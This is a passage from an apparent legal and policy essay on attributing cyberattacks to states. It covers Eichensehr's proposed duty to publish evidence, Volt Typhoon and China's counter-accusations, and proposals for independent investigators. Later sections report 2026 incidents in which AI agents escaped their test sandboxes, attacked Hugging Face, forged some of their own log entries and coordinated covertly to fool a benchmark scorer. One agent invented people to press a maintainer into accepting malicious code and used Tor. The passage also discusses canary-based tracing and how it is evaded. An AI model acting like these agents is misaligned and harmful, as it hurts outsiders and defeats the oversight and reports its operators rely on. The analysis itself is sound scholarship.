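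She argues that a government that publishes evidence only as a matter of policy can stop at any time, and can't accuse others of breaking a rule when they publish none. Customary law would bind both sides. The United States and its allies often publish some evidence, but they insist that the law doesn't require it, which keeps the practice from becoming customary law. In her view, they could change this by describing publication as legally required, and other states could help by refusing to accept accusations made without evidence.

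Even if no court enforced it, a rule requiring governments to publish evidence would give other governments a standard to cite when they rejected a poorly supported accusation. They have no such standard now. But the rule might not be much firmer than policy, because a government could publish a few internet addresses and claim to have complied.

The next premise is that unsupported accusations do harm even when nobody retaliates. Some are false, and the accused state can't rebut evidence it has never seen. Such accusations also persuade mainly allies. In February 2020 the Czech foreign ministry condemned cyberattacks on Georgia that other governments had blamed on Russia. The ministry admitted it had no primary forensic evidence, but saw no reason to doubt its allies. A government that distrusted those allies would have had little reason to agree.

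Eichensehr also worries that false accusations could distort the law. Suppose Arden's electricity grid fails and Arden falsely blames Belmark. Arden could later attack another country's grid and cite Belmark's supposed attack as proof that states accept such operations. This worry is rather speculative, because one disputed incident would be poor evidence of what states accept as law, and other governments would probably object. A better reason for the rule is that the accusation harms Belmark, which has no way to clear its name.

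She then argues that publication would improve the accusations. Officials who expect outside experts to check their work have a reason to do it carefully, and neutral countries could judge the evidence instead of the accuser's reputation. Last, she argues that a rule would serve the United States' own interests. The United States runs many cyber operations, so other states will accuse it too, sometimes of things it hasn't done, and a rule would help it demand their evidence.

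The duty would apply even when the accuser did not claim a breach of international law, because much of the law on cyber operations is still unsettled and states need to know what others are doing. It would not apply to a security alert that named no state, or to the expulsion of ordinary spies. Prosecutors could avoid it by charging a hacker without mentioning a government. If they did name one, they might have to publish more than domestic law requires for an indictment.

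### What publication would cost

Governments usually object that publication exposes their sources. Eichensehr replies that they can stay silent in those cases or rely on evidence from private companies, and that detailed American indictments show how much governments can often reveal.

The attack on Sony Pictures supports that reply. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea but withheld much of its evidence to protect its sources. Several experts were sceptical, and the security company Norse claimed to have evidence that a Sony insider was responsible. The FBI listened to Norse but did not change its conclusion. A few weeks later the FBI's director, James Comey, revealed that the hackers had sometimes connected from internet addresses that only North Koreans used. The FBI could evidently publish more than it had at first, and the criticism probably encouraged it to.

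But this reply works better for some links in the chain than for others. Companies can often supply malware and server records. If Arden's only proof that Belmark ordered an attack comes from an informant in Belmark's defence ministry, no company can supply a substitute, and publishing the proof could get the informant killed. Eichensehr recognises that some attributions need intelligence that only powerful states have. Her rule is therefore hard to apply to the last step, which links the machines to the state. If evidence about the machines is enough, outsiders can't check the accusation against the state. If it isn't, Arden may have to keep quiet about an attack that it has correctly traced to Belmark.

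Letting governments publish evidence later, when secrecy may matter less, would help with some of these cases. American prosecutors published evidence about NotPetya 32 months after the White House's accusation.

Hackers can also use published evidence to learn how to hide. After reading the complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a careful hacker would stop using the same accounts for work and for attacks. Eichensehr mentions that accused states might welcome the chance to learn what a victim knows, which is a disadvantage for the victim. Whether publishing is still worthwhile depends on the evidence. If Arden publishes the addresses of the hackers' servers, other companies can block them and the hackers have to set up new servers. The hackers would learn just as much from seeing their email records published, but other companies couldn't do much with that information.

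A duty to publish evidence would probably also lead to fewer accusations. Eichensehr accepts this and thinks a few credible accusations would be better than a larger number that included unfounded ones. That is right if the rule mostly stops weak accusations, but it would also stop strong ones that rely on secret evidence. Suppose governments would otherwise make 100 accusations, 90 of them correct, and the rule stops 34 correct ones and six false ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to about 93% (56 of the remaining 60), but governments lose many more true accusations than false ones. These figures are invented, and others would make the rule look much better. Nobody has the real ones.

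Countries with few investigators would lose the most. They might know who had attacked them, perhaps from an ally's private briefing, but be unable to publish anything that others could check. Eichensehr recognizes this problem and hopes an international body could investigate for them.

Others might say that a duty to publish evidence is unnecessary because private companies already check accusations. The best example is the hack of the Democratic National Committee. CrowdStrike, the company that investigated it, blamed Russia in June 2016, and other companies had confirmed this by July. The American government accused Russia only weeks before the November election.

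Eichensehr sees these companies as a reason to adopt the rule, because they could check the evidence governments published. But the companies are an imperfect substitute for the rule. They look at attacks that interest their customers or bring publicity, and most of the companies that have confirmed accusations are Western. They can also disagree, as ESET did with CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, though outsiders could see why because both published their reasoning. Britain could have helped outsiders without risking its sources by saying whether it relied on CERT Polska's reports.

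The case for a duty to publish is therefore strong for technical evidence, which governments can usually release safely and others can use, but weaker for evidence about who gave the orders. Chen and colleagues make the milder recommendation that states avoid public attributions without sufficient support.

### China's answer to Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the Five Eyes' cyber agencies announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers, whom Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into critical infrastructure in the United States, including on Guam. The agencies published commands the hackers had typed, fingerprints of some files and advice on detecting them. The hackers mostly used software already installed on the victims' machines, so they left little malware to compare with other groups' tools. In February 2024 American agencies and their partners added that the hackers had been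 inside some networks for at least five years. The agencies did not publish the evidence connecting the hackers to the Chinese government.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation disinformation, and in 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports disputing it. Its analysts found that some internet addresses linked to Volt Typhoon also appeared in a security company's research on Dark Power, a ransomware gang, and concluded that the hackers were ordinary criminals. They also accused American agencies of inventing the threat to win money and surveillance powers from Congress. They cited Marble, a leaked CIA tool for obscuring who wrote a program, as evidence that the United States could frame others.

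The Chinese explanation is weak. Unrelated hackers often use the same hacked or rented machines, so a few shared addresses don't show that two groups are the same. A ransomware gang would also be unlikely to spend five years inside a water or power company's network without demanding a ransom. Marble shows that the CIA could disguise its own programs, but not that it was involved in these intrusions. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had made remarks at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December that the Americans present took as an indirect admission.

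China fairly complained that the agencies had not shown a link to its government. Because the agencies had published the technical evidence, China's analysts could examine it and outsiders could judge their response. Eichensehr's rule is meant to make such exchanges possible, even if the accused state argues badly.

### China's accusations against the NSA

Eichensehr warned in 2020 that if Western governments declined to set a standard for evidence, other accusers might set one. That March, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 had accused the CIA of spying on Chinese industries for eleven years. By 2025, Chinese authorities were making such accusations themselves and naming individuals.

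In April 2025 police in Harbin offered rewards for information about three people they described as NSA agents. They accused the three of attacking computer systems used for the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted that February. In October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The ministry said the NSA had stolen data from employees' phones in 2022 and later used 42 tools against the centre's network. China's computer emergency team published a technical report comparing one of the tools with DanderSpritz, NSA software that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in 2017.

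| Accusation or reply | Main public evidence | Public evidence for the link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon, by Microsoft and the Five Eyes (2023–24) | Commands, file fingerprints and detection advice | Very little |
| China's reply (2024) | Internet addresses shared with a ransomware gang, and a leaked CIA tool | A leaked tool, with no sign that anyone used it in these intrusions |
| Asian Winter Games, by the Harbin police (April 2025) | A description of the attacks and three names | No explanation of how police identified the three |
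| National Time Service Center, by the Ministry of State Security (October 2025) | A timeline and a technical description of the tools | Similarity to leaked NSA software, and activity mostly at night in Beijing |

Of China's accusations, the one about the time centre is the best supported, and it is plausible because a national time service is an obvious target for an intelligence agency. But the evidence has familiar weaknesses. Anyone could have studied DanderSpritz after the leak. Night in Beijing is daytime in Maryland, where the NSA is based, but hackers anywhere may prefer to work while the victim's staff are asleep.

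Western agencies were no more open about how they linked Volt Typhoon to a state. The clearest difference is in criminal cases. Harbin's police and American prosecutors have both named individual hackers, but the FBI affidavit against Park described the accounts and addresses that led to him, while the Harbin police published nothing comparable. Since the United States denies that international law requires states to publish evidence, it can call China's accusations unconvincing, but it can't consistently complain that China broke a rule by withholding proof.

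### Proposals for an independent body

Governments that won't publish their evidence might show it to investigators whom both sides trust. Eichensehr describes four proposals for a body of such investigators, from think tanks, a company and a university.

| Proposal | Who would sit on it | What it would do | How it would test the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank | States | Agree on who was responsible, recommend ways to calm the dispute and rule on damages | The accused state could answer once the body had high confidence |
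| Microsoft | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Analyse attacks and sometimes publish the results | Peer review |
| RAND, a research organisation, with Microsoft's funding | Technical, legal and policy experts, but no representatives of states | Investigate major attacks and publish findings | Common methods and measures of confidence |
| University of Washington researchers | Private-sector representatives | Attribute attacks without government involvement | Not described in her account |

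Cuba and Nicaragua suggested a multilateral attribution mechanism in the UN working group, according to Gronke and Steinbrecher. States did not reach consensus on it.

The designs differ most over what role governments should have. Microsoft wanted experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council, including Russia and China. The RAND researchers feared that states would influence the findings in their own favor and keep the body from investigating their own operations. Both concerns are reasonable, since a body with Russian members might never blame Russia, but Russia would see one without them as another Western accuser.

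Access to evidence is an even harder problem. A victim could hand over its logs, and companies could share malware. But the NSA would be very unlikely to show an intercepted message to a panel that included Chinese officials, and it might not trust a panel of academics with one either. An expert body without access to intelligence could check whether two attacks came from the same group, much as CERT Polska and ESET already do. But it often couldn't establish who gave the orders, which is the part of an accusation that most needs an independent check.

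The most capable governments also have little to gain from such a body. They can already investigate attacks themselves, and an independent finding might contradict them or expose their own hackers. Even within the EU, member states insist that attribution is a sovereign decision. Countries that can't investigate major attacks alone have the most to gain, but they have the least money and intelligence data to contribute.

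States have overcome similar resistance over chemical weapons. In June 2018 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24, despite Russia's objection, to let it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. But the organisation already had a treaty, inspectors and laboratories, and its members could decide by a two-thirds majority. There is no comparable treaty on cyber operations, and any state could block one in a UN forum that works by consensus.

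Eichensehr would welcome an international body, but only alongside the governments and companies that investigate now. Different accusers can persuade different audiences, and none has to wait for the others. A Chinese company might help investigate Russia, for example, even if it could never safely take part in a case against China. She also points out that a single body's mistakes or biases would damage every attribution that depended on it.

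The CyberPeace Institute, launched in 2019, helps civilian victims of cyberattacks and studies the attacks, but it said at its launch that it did not plan to attribute them to particular states.

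## Tracing an attack by an AI agent to its source

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools) broke into Hugging Face's servers. The agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI did not realise this until 20 July. In mid-July, even a panel of investigators whom everyone trusted could not have identified the source of the attack from Hugging Face's records alone.

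### What the victim's records showed on 17 July

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and that the company had informed law enforcement. Suppose that the next day a government analyst gets full access to Hugging Face's logs and has to tell a minister whether a foreign state was behind the attack.

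There was good evidence that the attack was automated. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, and The Decoder later reported roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or about one every twelve seconds. Speed alone does little to prove that an AI agent was involved, because an ordinary script can work as fast. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, rates nonstop activity as a weak sign for the same reason. But these agents found their way through an unfamiliar network, which a script would struggle to do.

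Hugging Face also thought the agents ran on a framework made for security research. That suggests their operator knew the field, but security companies, universities, criminals and intelligence services all do.

Hugging Face could not identify the model from the logs. An unreleased OpenAI research model had carried out most of the attack, and no outside analyst could have recognised it. Hugging Face had wrongly suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an openly downloadable model with no safeguards.

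It was also unclear whose agents they were. The agents had used login details that strangers had left exposed on the internet, and had worked through other people's accounts and machines, so many of the traces led to people who had nothing to do with the attack. The name of an OpenAI server did come up in Hugging Face's investigation, but it is not clear whether anyone had noticed it by 17 July. Even if someone had, OpenAI might have been another victim, because hackers often route attacks through machines they have broken into. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data, as a victim would.

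The logs contained nothing about orders, so the analyst would have had to guess at a motive from what the agents took. Hugging Face stores private models and data for many organisations, which would interest a spy agency. But some of the stolen material came from a cyber security benchmark, an odd target for so much effort. Experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed regard "state-level sophistication applied to trivial objectives" as a sign that an AI system may be out of control. This sign is not conclusive, because a state might want a benchmark to train its own hacking models.

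The analyst should have told the minister that an AI agent had almost certainly carried out the attack and that there was no basis for blaming any state. A resemblance to a known hacking group would not have changed this, because agents can imitate such groups. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still reported only that an agent was responsible.

### What OpenAI's records added

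According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems on 19 July, and staff traced it to tests using ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

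The matching credentials were not yet proof, because two thieves could have found the same ones. But Hugging Face's investigators had also seen the OpenAI server name and the outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had been using. The three matches together are almost certainly not a coincidence. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Willison (2026) observed in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned this only because it had asked for help cancelling credentials.

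| Question | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an AI agent? | Almost certainly | Yes, with logs of individual runs |
| Which model? | Unknown | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Whose agents? | Unknown, apart from an ambiguous server name | OpenAI's |
| On whose orders? | Unknown | OpenAI had set them hacking exercises, and says it did not intend the attack |
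| Why? | Unknown | To cheat on the exercises |

The operator's records also showed that agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, its responders linked suspicious internal activity to an ExploitGym test but advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, restricted access to it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

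OpenAI let outsiders check part of this evidence. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

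Many of the models had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI first announced that the models were trying to get the solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The victim would have found it very hard to guess either aim.

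The logs are imperfect evidence because the agents tampered with some of them. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the false entries it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out larger forgeries. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts METR examined. But METR also found that the agents' preparations for faking an entry stayed visible in the transcript, which would have made extensive forgery harder to hide.

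OpenAI defined the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the findings. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. These arrangements mainly affect how far readers can trust the claim that nobody ordered the attack, because almost all the evidence for it came from OpenAI. The conclusion that the agents were OpenAI's is less affected, because Hugging Face's separate records support it and it embarrassed OpenAI.

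The victim, Hugging Face, also changed its account. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, later corrected the length it had given for the attack, and on 30 July corrected what it had attributed to third parties. A government that had relied on the first versions might have had to issue corrections too.

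### The UK institute's test

The second incident began on 25 July, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs, which involved seven models.

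Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. But one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models would behave this way elsewhere.

That agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

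In 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan inserted a back door into XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after unfamiliar accounts had pressed its maintainer to accept help. To the maintainer, this would have looked like the work of patient human hackers. Many researchers suspected a state.

The agent also used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. If a foreign intelligence service had seen through that, it would have found a computer belonging to the British government. With a human hacker, such a discovery would nearly settle who was responsible. Here it would have identified the right operator and suggested the wrong explanation, because according to AISI nobody had told the agent to target anyone outside the exercise. (Whether Britain answers for the agent in law is a separate question.)

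AISI detected the Tor traffic on 28 July through its own monitoring. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour, and AISI later informed GitHub, which hosted the project, and other affected parties.

A suspicious foreign government could still point to the instructions. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents sometimes behaved this way with correct instructions, so the error can't be the whole explanation. AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and planned a review by METR.

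### Evidence that someone directed the agent

In November 2025, Anthropic reported with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage against roughly thirty targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Anthropic published little evidence for the link to China, but as the vendor it could see what the operators had typed.

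The spies had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests. OpenAI's agents were told, in a genuine exercise, to pursue advanced hacking. An investigator who recovered only one instruction from either case could therefore easily mistake the spies' campaign for an authorised exercise, or the genuine exercise for an attack.

The full sequence of instructions is much better evidence. If an operator names a real target, reviews what the agent has found there and tells it to continue, the operator is directing the attack. In the OpenAI case, METR found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, largely to help other agents cheat. An agent's written reasoning can be misleading, but matching reasoning and messages from hundreds of agents would be difficult to invent.

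Investigators can sometimes get this evidence without a vendor's help. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a campaign in which researchers at OpenAnalysis recovered the attackers' prompts, session logs and records of policy violations from a hacked machine that had Claude and OpenAI's Codex installed.

The operator's later conduct also helps show whether it approved the attack. A spy agency keeps and uses what its agent steals, whereas OpenAI and AISI stopped their tests, told the victims and published what had happened. A guilty state could imitate some of this, but it would have to give up the operation. Resuming the same activity after learning about the harm would suggest approval. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but its responders had by then found damage only to OpenAI's own systems, so the restart looks like a misjudgement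 rather than approval of an attack on Hugging Face.

The lack of a recorded instruction to attack is weak evidence that a state did not intend one. Suppose Belmark's intelligence service gives an AI agent a vague task and open internet access, expecting it to attack Arden's port, but never writes that expectation down. The logs would look much like those of an accident. To show that Belmark expected the attack, Arden would need an informant, an intercepted conversation, or a pattern of similar apparent accidents that all helped Belmark.

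### Tracing an agent through its vendor

The victim sees what an agent does, and the company that hosts the model (the vendor) sees which customer account is using it, but neither alone can link the agent's actions to the account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for them to make that link together.

An authorised investigator, such as a police force, plants a distinctive signal, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The canary might be an invented order number on a web page. The investigator notes when the agent reads the page and asks vendors to search for the number in their logs from a few minutes either side of that time. If a vendor finds the number, it can identify the account and then warn the owner, suspend the account or hand over the details under a legal order.

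Exact codes work well if the operator isn't trying to hide. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted in conversations and in the responses of practice servers. But an operator who rewords everything before it reaches the model will destroy the code, so the researchers also use traits of the content, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout. The investigator secretly picks several traits from a longer list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain enough of them. The table gives results with five planted traits.

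| Setting | Traits needed for a match | Found with no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the traits | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Evasion makes the agent less effective, because it needs much of the information that the rewriting removes. In separate runs of the hacking exercises, rewriting aimed at the traits cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% in one configuration and from 31% to 9% in another. In conversations, a determined operator evaded tracing about four times in five at the setting shown, but planting nine traits worked better.

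If 10,000 sessions are active when the agent reads the planted content, an error rate of 3.6% would produce about 360 false matches in addition to the correct one. The researchers describe the result as a list of leads, and no government should accuse anyone on that basis. Repeating the test with fresh traits would help. If the errors were independent, three rounds would leave less than one false match on average and still catch the right session about 90% of the time.

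The tests used synthetic conversations, archived web pages and 15 custom hacking challenges, not a vendor's live logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

In the Hugging Face case, the stolen credentials happened to work as a canary because both companies could recognise them. Hugging Face could in principle have sent vendors some other unique text that its servers had returned to the agents, but OpenAI would have had to search the logs of its internal research as well as its customers' accounts. The protocol also assumes that the vendor is honest, and in this case the vendor was also the operator.

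The AISI case fits the protocol better. A maintainer could have put a code in a reply to the agent, and Anthropic might have found AISI's account by searching for that code. The match would not have shown whether AISI ordered the attack. To determine that, investigators would have needed the instructions in the logs.

### HANSARD's tiers of evidence

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, start from the problem METR met, that the agents under investigation help to produce the record. They propose recording what agents do at points the agents can't control, including every model call, use of a tool and message to another agent. Each entry would carry a number and a cryptographic link to the previous one, so that investigators could detect deletions as well as changes. The operator would have to set this up before anything went wrong. What investigators could later claim would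 depend on the evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from ordinary logs | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | A sealed record, with proof that it is complete and unaltered | What the record contains |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that test what caused the harm | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent records held by separate organisations | Which person or organisation the agents acted for |

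In a replay, investigators rerun the recorded events without one of the agents and see whether the harm still happens. This can mislead when several agents do the same work. Suppose three agents each have the password to the port's network, and any of them would have wiped the software. The software is wiped whichever agent investigators remove, so each appears not to have caused the harm.

Sardianos and colleagues therefore compare the effect of removing all the agents, v(A), with the sum of the effects of removing them one at a time:

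ρ = (v(A) − sum of individual effects) / v(A)

Here v(A) is 1 because removing all three agents prevents the harm. Each individual effect is 0, so ρ = 1, which means the harm came from the group. If the agents had worked in sequence and each step had been essential, each individual effect would be 1 and ρ would be (1 − 3) / 1 = −2.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so removing any one of them would probably have made little difference. That does not complicate attributing the attack to OpenAI, which ran them all, but it would matter if the agents had belonged to several owners.

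Nobody has yet built or tested the HANSARD design. Replays may be impossible if the vendor of a commercial model changes it without notice, and the cost of recording everything is unknown. Agents may also communicate through a channel that nobody thought to monitor, as OpenAI's agents did.

The tiers are also a poor measure of how strong a case is. Without a sealed record, no finding can rise above E0. Unless OpenAI kept a sealed record that it has not described, the attribution of the Hugging Face attack would count as a hypothesis, even though two companies' records match and the operator has admitted it. The tiers make more sense as a target for operators than as a standard of proof for governments.

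### Openly downloadable models and uncooperative operators

The tracing protocol fails against an operator that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, because there is no vendor to ask. Chocron and colleagues exclude such cases from their study. The protocol can cover an open model if a hosting company runs it, because the company keeps account records. HANSARD's replays can work well on a model that the operator hosts itself, but only if the operator cooperates.

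Hugging Face's own investigation shows that running a private copy of a model is practical. Commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, on its own servers. It noted that this kept the data on its systems, and an attacker who ran a model this way would have the same privacy.

Bollinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about detection. They consider traffic to the few large cloud providers that run advanced models the most reliable sign available to outsiders, but warn that agents leave fewer visible traces as they move to local machines. Chocron and colleagues expect many attackers to keep using hosted models because those are the most capable. Their protocol will become less useful if privately run copies are capable enough for these attacks.

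A vendor can also refuse to help. If Belmark's spies use a Belmark company's model, the government can order the company to report no match, or to name an innocent customer. Even an honest vendor can identify only the account, which the spies may have opened under a false name or stolen. HANSARD depends even more on the operator's cooperation, and an intelligence service planning an attack is very unlikely to install a system designed to expose it.

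Arden would then have to rely on older kinds of evidence, such as payments for servers, intercepted messages, an informant or a captured machine. Without any of these, Arden might establish that an agent in Belmark attacked the port but be unable to check Belmark's claim that the agent acted on its own.

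## Whether a state answers for an AI it did not direct

If Belmark replies that the agent acted on its own, the strength of that defence depends mostly on who ran the agent. If Belmark's intelligence service ran it, Belmark can't escape attribution by blaming the software. If a private company ran it, the defence is nearly complete. If nobody ran it, the attribution rules barely apply, because they all concern acts by a person or an organisation.

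Even after a successful attribution, Arden would have to show that Belmark broke an obligation, and some obligations depend on what a state intended.

### An agent run by a state body

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a government department, so it is a state organ under Article 4 and its conduct counts as Britain's, even though it tests software and has no military or intelligence role. If the software maintainer whom its agent pressed to accept malicious code lives in the United States, the American government might ask whether Britain itself had targeted someone on American soil.

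The usual answer, which legal scholar Samuli Haataja gives in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), is that an autonomous program is a tool, and officials who acquire, program or use it in their official capacity act for the state. Behavior that the program's makers hadn't foreseen does not by itself prevent attribution. One of Haataja's examples is Mayhem, which won a 2016 American contest for programs that find, repair and exploit software flaws without human help. Its developers chose its goal and techniques but were "often surprised" by its decisions.

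On this view, attribution to Britain is straightforward, because the institute's staff started the agent. But a lawyer could say either that Britain used software to submit the malicious code, or that it ran a hacking exercise that led to the submission. The first description suits malware that attacks a target its operators picked. The second suits the institute's agent better, because nobody there chose the project or the maintainer. Both descriptions involve conduct by Britain, but under the second the United States would also have to show that the exercise legally caused the harm.

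Article 7, the rule on state organs that disobey instructions, probably isn't needed here, though it seems to fit an agent that exceeds its limits. Haataja looks at whether the official who used the program acted with apparent authority, even if the program went further than anyone wanted. The institute's staff were running the exercise as part of their job. Article 7 would matter if an employee had connected the agents to the internet against orders, and the connection would then still be Britain's act.

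Article 7 is awkward to apply to the agent itself. It covers an "organ, person or entity" that acts in an official capacity, and it excludes purely private conduct. British law doesn't make the agent an official, and it is hard to say what private conduct would mean for a program. If the agent stole cryptocurrency to rent itself more servers, a judge would have to decide whether it was still acting in an official capacity. This problem doesn't arise if the judge treats the institute as the organ and the agent as its equipment.

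### Whether an AI agent is still a tool

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* explains why an autonomous program can count as a tool. It defines autonomy as control that people exercise in advance instead of continuously, by setting a goal for which the program may work out the steps. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches a similar conclusion about weapons because a commander always remains responsible for authorising their use. Haataja thinks the link to the state would remain even if a country gave software some legal personality.

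Governments have said much the same in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper that the Australian Army Research Centre quotes, Estonia and Finland called machine independence "undesirable but also highly unlikely in the foreseeable future", because it would require human-like or superhuman AI. In 2022 the expert group on these weapons affirmed that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including those involving such weapons. These statements rule out the argument that AI creates a legal vacuum, but they don't settle the harder question of when something an AI chose to do is a wrongful act of the state.

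The weapons talks have also barely addressed hacking. According to Liivoja and Väljataga, participants "studiously avoided" discussing autonomous cyber weapons, while the separate talks on cyber operations noted only that autonomy could make the technology less predictable. Neither forum considered a civilian agency testing an AI agent that attacks third parties.

Legal experts at a November 2025 workshop were divided over AI-enabled cyber operations. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), some thought the existing rules are generally sufficient because AI changes the degree of such operations but not their kind. Others wanted lawyers to revisit that conclusion as the technology develops.

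Some critics of the tool view say a state answers for a fully autonomous machine only if it has direct and effective control over what the machine does. This mistakenly applies the test for private groups to a state's own equipment, as Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. If a military cyber command uses the system, Article 4 applies, and nobody has to prove control over each action.

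Pacholska makes an exception for weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and that nobody can stop once they engage a target. A state that used such a weapon should answer for it roughly as it answers for its organs. No such weapon existed in 2022. The agents of July 2026 partly fit this description because they abandoned the limits of their exercises, but people could still stop them, as the institute did.

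International law generally finds a state's intentions in the people who act for it. If the agent were treated as a state organ, its plan to deceive a maintainer might count as Britain's intention, although no British official had any such plan. A tool has no intentions that a court could attribute to its owner. Treating the agent as a tool gives the more sensible result for systems that people can still switch off.

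However, its supporters can overestimate how predictable autonomous tools are. According to the Australian study, the effects of offensive operations with these tools are generally known in advance. That is reasonable for malware built to damage one type of machine, but OpenAI did not know that its agents would attack Hugging Face. Boutin takes unpredictability more seriously in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, arguing that a state can incur responsibility before deployment if it fails to ensure that a system it develops or buys complies with the state's obligations. In the institute's case, that would mean examining the decisions people made about internet access, filters and instructions.

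Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that could make matters worse. A state would be responsible for harm that its autonomous cyber weapon caused within the limits of its authorisation, even if no person chose the target. But the state could avoid responsibility by showing that it had enough human control at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Neither fact would defeat attribution to the state under present law. A government whose agent left its exercise and attacked outsiders would try this defence.

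The control requirement is strict, though. A system gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the state understands it, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. The weights are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. The total must exceed this threshold:

threshold = 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking of the possible targets is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With R = 15, the threshold is 0.875 if π is 0.85, and 0.98 if the target is certainly civilian. The paper's hypothetical well-governed system scores 0.91, so it would meet the first threshold but not the second. A state whose weapon hit a hospital could therefore almost never use the defence. But the weights and R are only illustrations, and governments negotiating a treaty could easily choose more lenient values,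 so it would be safer to drop the exception.

### An agent run by a private laboratory

OpenAI is a private company, and its agents attacked another company with a large American presence. To make this a dispute between states, suppose the agents had broken into the servers of a French public hospital and France wanted to hold the United States responsible.

Article 4 doesn't apply, because OpenAI is not an American state organ. Article 5 would apply only if American law had given OpenAI a public power and OpenAI was exercising it when it ran the tests. That leaves Article 8, which applies only if the United States instructed, directed or controlled OpenAI. Regulating a company or being its customer doesn't meet that test. France would also have to connect the government to the break-in, which the company itself had not ordered. The table shows which further facts would help.

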